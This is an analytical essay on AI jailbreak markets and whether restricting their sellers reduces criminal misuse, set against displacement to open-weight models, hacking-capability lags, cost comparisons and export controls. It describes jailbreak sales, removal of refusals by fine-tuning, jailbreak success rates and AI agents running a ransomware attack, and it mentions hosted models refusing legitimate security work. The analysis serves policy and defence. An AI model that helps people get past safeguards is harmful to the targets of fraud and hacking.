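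A paid course on a criminal forum is a harder case. The seller takes 300 customers, never learns their names and posts a notice that the material is for educational purposes only. Under the explosives test, the seller might argue that they knew of no particular customer's plans. A jury could still infer intent from the choice of forum, the examples in the course and the seller's replies to customers who ask for help. If a customer writes that a bank's new filter is blocking his messages and the seller sends back a version that gets through, the seller knows what the help is for, and the notice won't make much difference.

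This kind of evidence comes from people's messages to each other, which a provider usually can't see and police often can't get without a seizure or an arrest. The outcome of a prosecution therefore depends heavily on whether the seller kept records and whether a customer is willing to testify. A seller who posts a finished product and never answers questions also runs less legal risk than one who helps customers.

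## Whether restricting specialists reduces misuse

When a provider closes a seller's accounts, or a court punishes the seller, misuse falls only if some of the customers then give up or do less harm. The argument that it will fall has five premises:

1. Many would-be attackers can't get past a leading model's safeguards alone.
2. The skill they lack is scarce.
3. They can buy it.
4. Providers or the law can reach the people who sell it.
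5. Buyers who lose their seller don't get equal help elsewhere.

Restricting sellers of jailbreaks can reduce misuse only if jailbreaks are hard, few people have the skill to replace sellers who leave, the products work, customers can find them, and customers can't get the same help from a free download. These conditions don't have to be completely true, but the benefit shrinks with each one that is only partly true.

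### Who needs a seller

People on criminal forums seem to find the leading models hard to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues studied those forums and found complaints that jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, describes users who asked for Claude jailbreaks and were told that the easy public ones were gone and that new ones were expensive to develop because the accounts involved eventually got closed.

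A model's answer is of limited use to someone who can't judge or apply it. Check Point's main example of effective criminal use is VoidLink, a set of hacking tools for Linux computers that the company at first took for the work of an organised team. One developer built it with a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance, producing more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. The developer's plan had scheduled 30 weeks of work for three teams. Check Point attributes the result to the developer's security expertise and disciplined way of working with AI, and mentions no specialist who sold the developer anything. Most of the forum users it watched typed requests into a chatbot as if it were a search engine and got unsophisticated results.

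The developer of VoidLink didn't need a seller, and many of the people asking for ready-made malware would not have known what to do with it. Sellers therefore probably matter most to people between these extremes, who know enough about crime to use a good answer but can't get one from a mainstream model. A fraudster who already runs a phishing business is a plausible example.

The amount of expertise a buyer needs may be falling. Axios describes a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer, in which one hacker used AI agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. A specialist at Sysdig, which uncovered the attack, thought someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Walton, the analyst at Expel, was less impressed, noting that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom and that the attack encrypted the victim's data irrecoverably.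 An experienced extortionist would probably have noticed both mistakes, since victims have no reason to pay for data they can't get back. But the victim still lost the data, so even an incompetent attacker can do serious damage.

As models carry out more of an attack, a working jailbreak becomes more useful to people with little expertise. That strengthens the case for restricting people who sell jailbreaks, as long as buyers can't get a similarly capable model that doesn't refuse.

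### How scarce the skill is

Skill at breaking into computers is different from skill at getting a model to help. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of hacking skill used to protect most computers. Attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or hit thousands with generic tools, because tailoring an attack to each small business cost too much. AI agents can tailor attacks cheaply. The agents don't have to be expert hackers, since an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing can profit even if most fail.

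If that is right, the main obstacle left for many criminals is getting a capable model to help them, and people who can do that become more important. How scarce those people are depends on the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company known elsewhere as Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic and were comparing a competitor's product with their own, so the result for Claude deserves more caution than the result for GLM-5.3. But the difference between the models fits FAR.AI's finding that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others.

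People may also be able to use AI systems instead of human specialists. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that AI systems can get past other models' safeguards on their own. If this becomes cheap and reliable against the best-defended models, specialists will have less to sell, and restricting them will do less to reduce misuse.

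Fine-tuning is a rarer skill, at least on the forums. Check Point found that users mostly talked about fine-tuning as something they hoped to do. Their estimates for getting a good unrestricted model ranged from $5,000 to $50,000 and from three to 12 months, and they admitted that such models made a lot of things up. However, this scarcity matters less when one person can publish a fine-tuned model for others to use, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" models.

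Jailbreaks for hosted models don't last as long as those for open-weight models, so somebody has to keep finding new ones. The skill needed to find them is therefore scarce mainly for the best-defended hosted models, and only while their providers keep improving the safeguards.

### Finding a seller and reaching one

Would-be attackers can buy help, although many of them pay for something that doesn't work. Check Point also saw early signs of a more informal trade, in which people who ran models on their own machines offered to produce forbidden material on request. Fraud may deter some buyers without any enforcement, since a customer who has lost money to one seller may be slower to pay another. Because some customers never get a working product, closing a seller also prevents less misuse than its customer list suggests.

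Most of the services that investigators have examined rented hosted models, so AI providers can act against their sellers. Such action hasn't ended the trade, since Xanthorox survived Google's action and criminals kept stealing API keys after Microsoft sued Storm-2139. When a seller runs an open-weight model on private machines, no AI provider can close the account, so enforcement falls to the police, payment companies and the website's host.

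A provider also loses information when it closes a seller's accounts. It can't see what the seller does next on a private machine, so its records will overstate how much misuse it has prevented. Leaving the accounts open would still be worse, because the buyers would go on getting help.

### Displacement

Displacement happens when someone who loses one source of help turns to another, such as a different provider, an open-weight model or a criminal tool that doesn't use AI. The control then moves some or all of the misuse instead of preventing it. If a fraudster switches to a weaker model and sends half as many convincing emails, the fraud continues, but the control has prevented some harm.

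The effect of restricting specialists depends heavily on how many of their customers can find an equally good replacement, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a leading model and 700 of them can't get past its safeguards. If 30% of those 700 buy something that works, sellers are helping 210 people. If providers close half the sellers' supply, 105 people lose that help. If 60% of the 105 find an equally good replacement, the restriction has stopped 42 people from getting such help. If 90% do, it has stopped about ten, even though providers closed the same number of accounts.

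The best-documented examples of displacement involve honest people, such as Matt Brown, a security consultant who turned to GLM 5.3 after hosted models blocked some of his work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. It also says that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 when closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI.

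These cases show that an open-weight model can replace a hosted one for some real security work and that skilled people will switch when they have to, but not that Kriminal's customers could do the same. IBTimes UK points out that running a model locally takes suitable hardware, technical knowledge and extra configuration, all of which a professional like Brown can manage more easily. The people most likely to buy a jailbreak are the least able to set up a replacement.

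Evidence from early 2026 suggested that criminals who lost access to commercial models could not easily switch to running models locally. A vendor of hacking tools, quoted by Check Point, had looked into running models locally and found it "more of a burden than something productive". In tests of an open-source security framework, commercial models reliably produced code that compiled, at a cost of about three cents per software flaw, while locally run models often produced broken code.

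But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that it removed most of the friction for attackers, because they could now run a nearly leading model in private on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. He may be right about what became possible. It is much harder to establish how many criminals have done it, because the best records of criminal AI use come from companies such as Anthropic and Google, which can't see what people do with Zhipu's model on private machines.

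Many buyers won't have to switch models themselves. If Kriminal's operators replaced Grok with an open-weight model, their customers might notice only that the answers were worse. So whether displacement undoes the benefit of restricting sellers depends more on how good a model the sellers can run than on what buyers can do.

### How far open-weight models lag

Testers agree that the best open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, but disagree on how many. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older hosted models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2 the same month in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research organisation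 Epoch AI, measured the lag of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports the US government's estimate of it.

| Open-weight model | Delay behind hosted models at hacking | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
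| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About 4 months | US government, according to Reuters |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

AISI matched each open-weight model with a hosted model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

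Estimates of how far open models lag can vary a good deal with the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared general abilities on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on material that resembles a public benchmark, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found it narrowing for hacking, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in overall ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

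On some narrow tests, GLM-5.3 has almost closed the gap with restricted models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April, did so in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. That put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and only about one point below GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for vetted customers.

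Hosted models are still far ahead of open-weight models at completing whole attacks. In tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. CAISI also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but remained well below the latest hosted models.

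A buyer who needs one exploit for a known flaw may therefore lose little by moving to an open-weight model, while a buyer who wants a model to carry out a whole break-in could lose most of the value. The results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also come from different ends of the scale. Mythos Preview was the leading model in April, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

Cost favours open-weight models. AISI compared what the models cost on tasks that both solved every time, at the prices their developers advertised:

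| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average task that both solved every time | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| Average task that both solved every time | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| One long run on a simulated network | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
| One long run on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |

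A long run with DeepSeek's model cost about 1/70 as much as one with Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model got less far. These prices are for use over the internet, so they don't include the cost of setting up private machines. Most of the expense of an open-weight model is therefore in getting started.

### Controls that remain once the weights are public

A few controls remain after a developer publishes a model's weights, and they work better against sellers than against people who run a model for themselves.

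A licence is the weakest of these restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including altering the model and selling the result. A stricter licence could forbid removing the model's refusals, but a criminal willing to commit fraud is unlikely to respect it. It might still give legitimate companies a clear reason to refuse to host an altered copy.

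Hosting platforms have more practical power. Hugging Face could remove models whose publishers advertise them for crime, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable ones. Anyone who already had a copy could post it elsewhere, so this would mainly stop casual users. Companies that run open-weight models for customers, like Kriminal's supplier of Llama, can do much more, because a seller they cut off would have to run the model on its own.

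A seller who does run the model probably needs a cloud provider, since few people own the eight data-centre chips Saxe mentions. The provider could check the customer's identity and act on complaints, but inspecting what customers do on its computers would alarm those such as banks and hospitals. Unlike Anthropic, it may have only the size and timing of the rental to judge by.

Smaller models also don't need rented machines. *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen on a Mac laptop. On a financial app and a voting app, the small model reported about as many flaws as much larger models running in the cloud. This depended on well-designed supporting software, and the model had the apps' source code, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't have. The result helps companies that can't send their code to a cloud service, but it also suggests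 that controls on computing power won't reach everybody. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models' capabilities became available on consumer hardware within about a year.

Developers can also try to build a model that resists alteration. Refusals alone don't achieve this. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still performed most of its normal tasks. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that this helps much with hacking, because a model that understands software can work out an attack without having read about it. It could work better in biology, where a dangerous answer may depend more on particular facts.

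A developer has the most control just before release. Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for about two weeks. That gave the partners time to look for flaws in their own software, but Project Glasswing's members had months with Mythos Preview.

Governments could require longer delays, but so far they have mostly focused on hosted models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover open-source models. An American framework would in any case have little power over a developer in Beijing.

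Draft export controls that China published on 16 October 2026 could matter more. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or an API. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

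The exemption means the rules would not affect GLM-5.3, since anybody can already download it, but they might affect its successors. If the list covered a future model, even a simplified licence would let the Chinese government ask for a delay or better safeguards before the weights were released. But the rules also serve China's rivalry with the United States, and nothing in the draft's published aims shows that officials would hold back a popular Chinese model because criminals abroad might use it.

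### When delay and added cost are worth having

Someone who accepts all this can still defend restrictions on sellers. If a criminal has to wait six months for an open-weight model as good as today's hosted ones, or spend $5,000 setting one up, the restriction has had some effect even though the criminal eventually gets the model. How much it helps depends on the criminal and on what defenders do with the extra time.

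Added cost mainly deters small-scale criminals. A criminal's profit is n(pV − c) − F, where n is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the takings from a success, c the cost per attempt and F the set-up cost. In the example below, the costs per attempt are close to AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and the set-up cost is the lowest forum estimate Check Point collected. The chances of success and the takings of $2,000 are invented.

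| | Hosted model, through a jailbreak | Open-weight model, set up alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Cost per attempt | $15 | $6 |
| Set-up cost | None | $5,000 |
| Result of 200 attempts | $1,000 profit | $4,200 loss |
| Result of 10,000 attempts | $50,000 profit | $35,000 profit |

The small criminal would give up, while the large one would carry on with 30% less profit. That supports the view that restrictions work best on amateurs, but the added cost deters them only if no seller spreads it across many customers. If a seller sets up the open-weight model and divides the $5,000 among 100 customers, each pays $50, and the small criminal makes $750 in profit from 200 attempts. The police and payment companies therefore still have a reason to pursue sellers whom no AI provider can reach.

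Delay is useful when defenders start preparing before criminals catch up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and Fasano and colleagues make the same case for Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. If a hospital needs six months to replace vulnerable software and starts when the hosted model appears, a six-month lag protects it. If it starts only after the first attacks, the lag just postpones the harm. The Glasswing partners started early, but many haven't said how many flaws they have fixed.

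Defenders also differ in how fast they can move, which is central to a disagreement about open-weight models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, which is a reason to let everyone have it. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself is good evidence for Delangue's side, but the company has unusually skilled staff. Most hospitals are closer to Papadatos's description, and they gain the most from delay if someone helps them use the extra time.

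Delaying wider access to a model helps least against flaws discovered after the delay began. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the time between Firefox's makers publishing the code that fixes a flaw and users receiving the update. They used GLM-5.3 to turn the published fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone who pays $12.99 a month for Kriminal is unlikely to spend that much, but a professional gang could. Early access to Mythos Preview in April would not have protected Firefox users from these attacks, because each fix reveals a new flaw that attackers can exploit until users update. Whichever model an attacker has, browser makers could protect users by shipping updates sooner after publishing the code.
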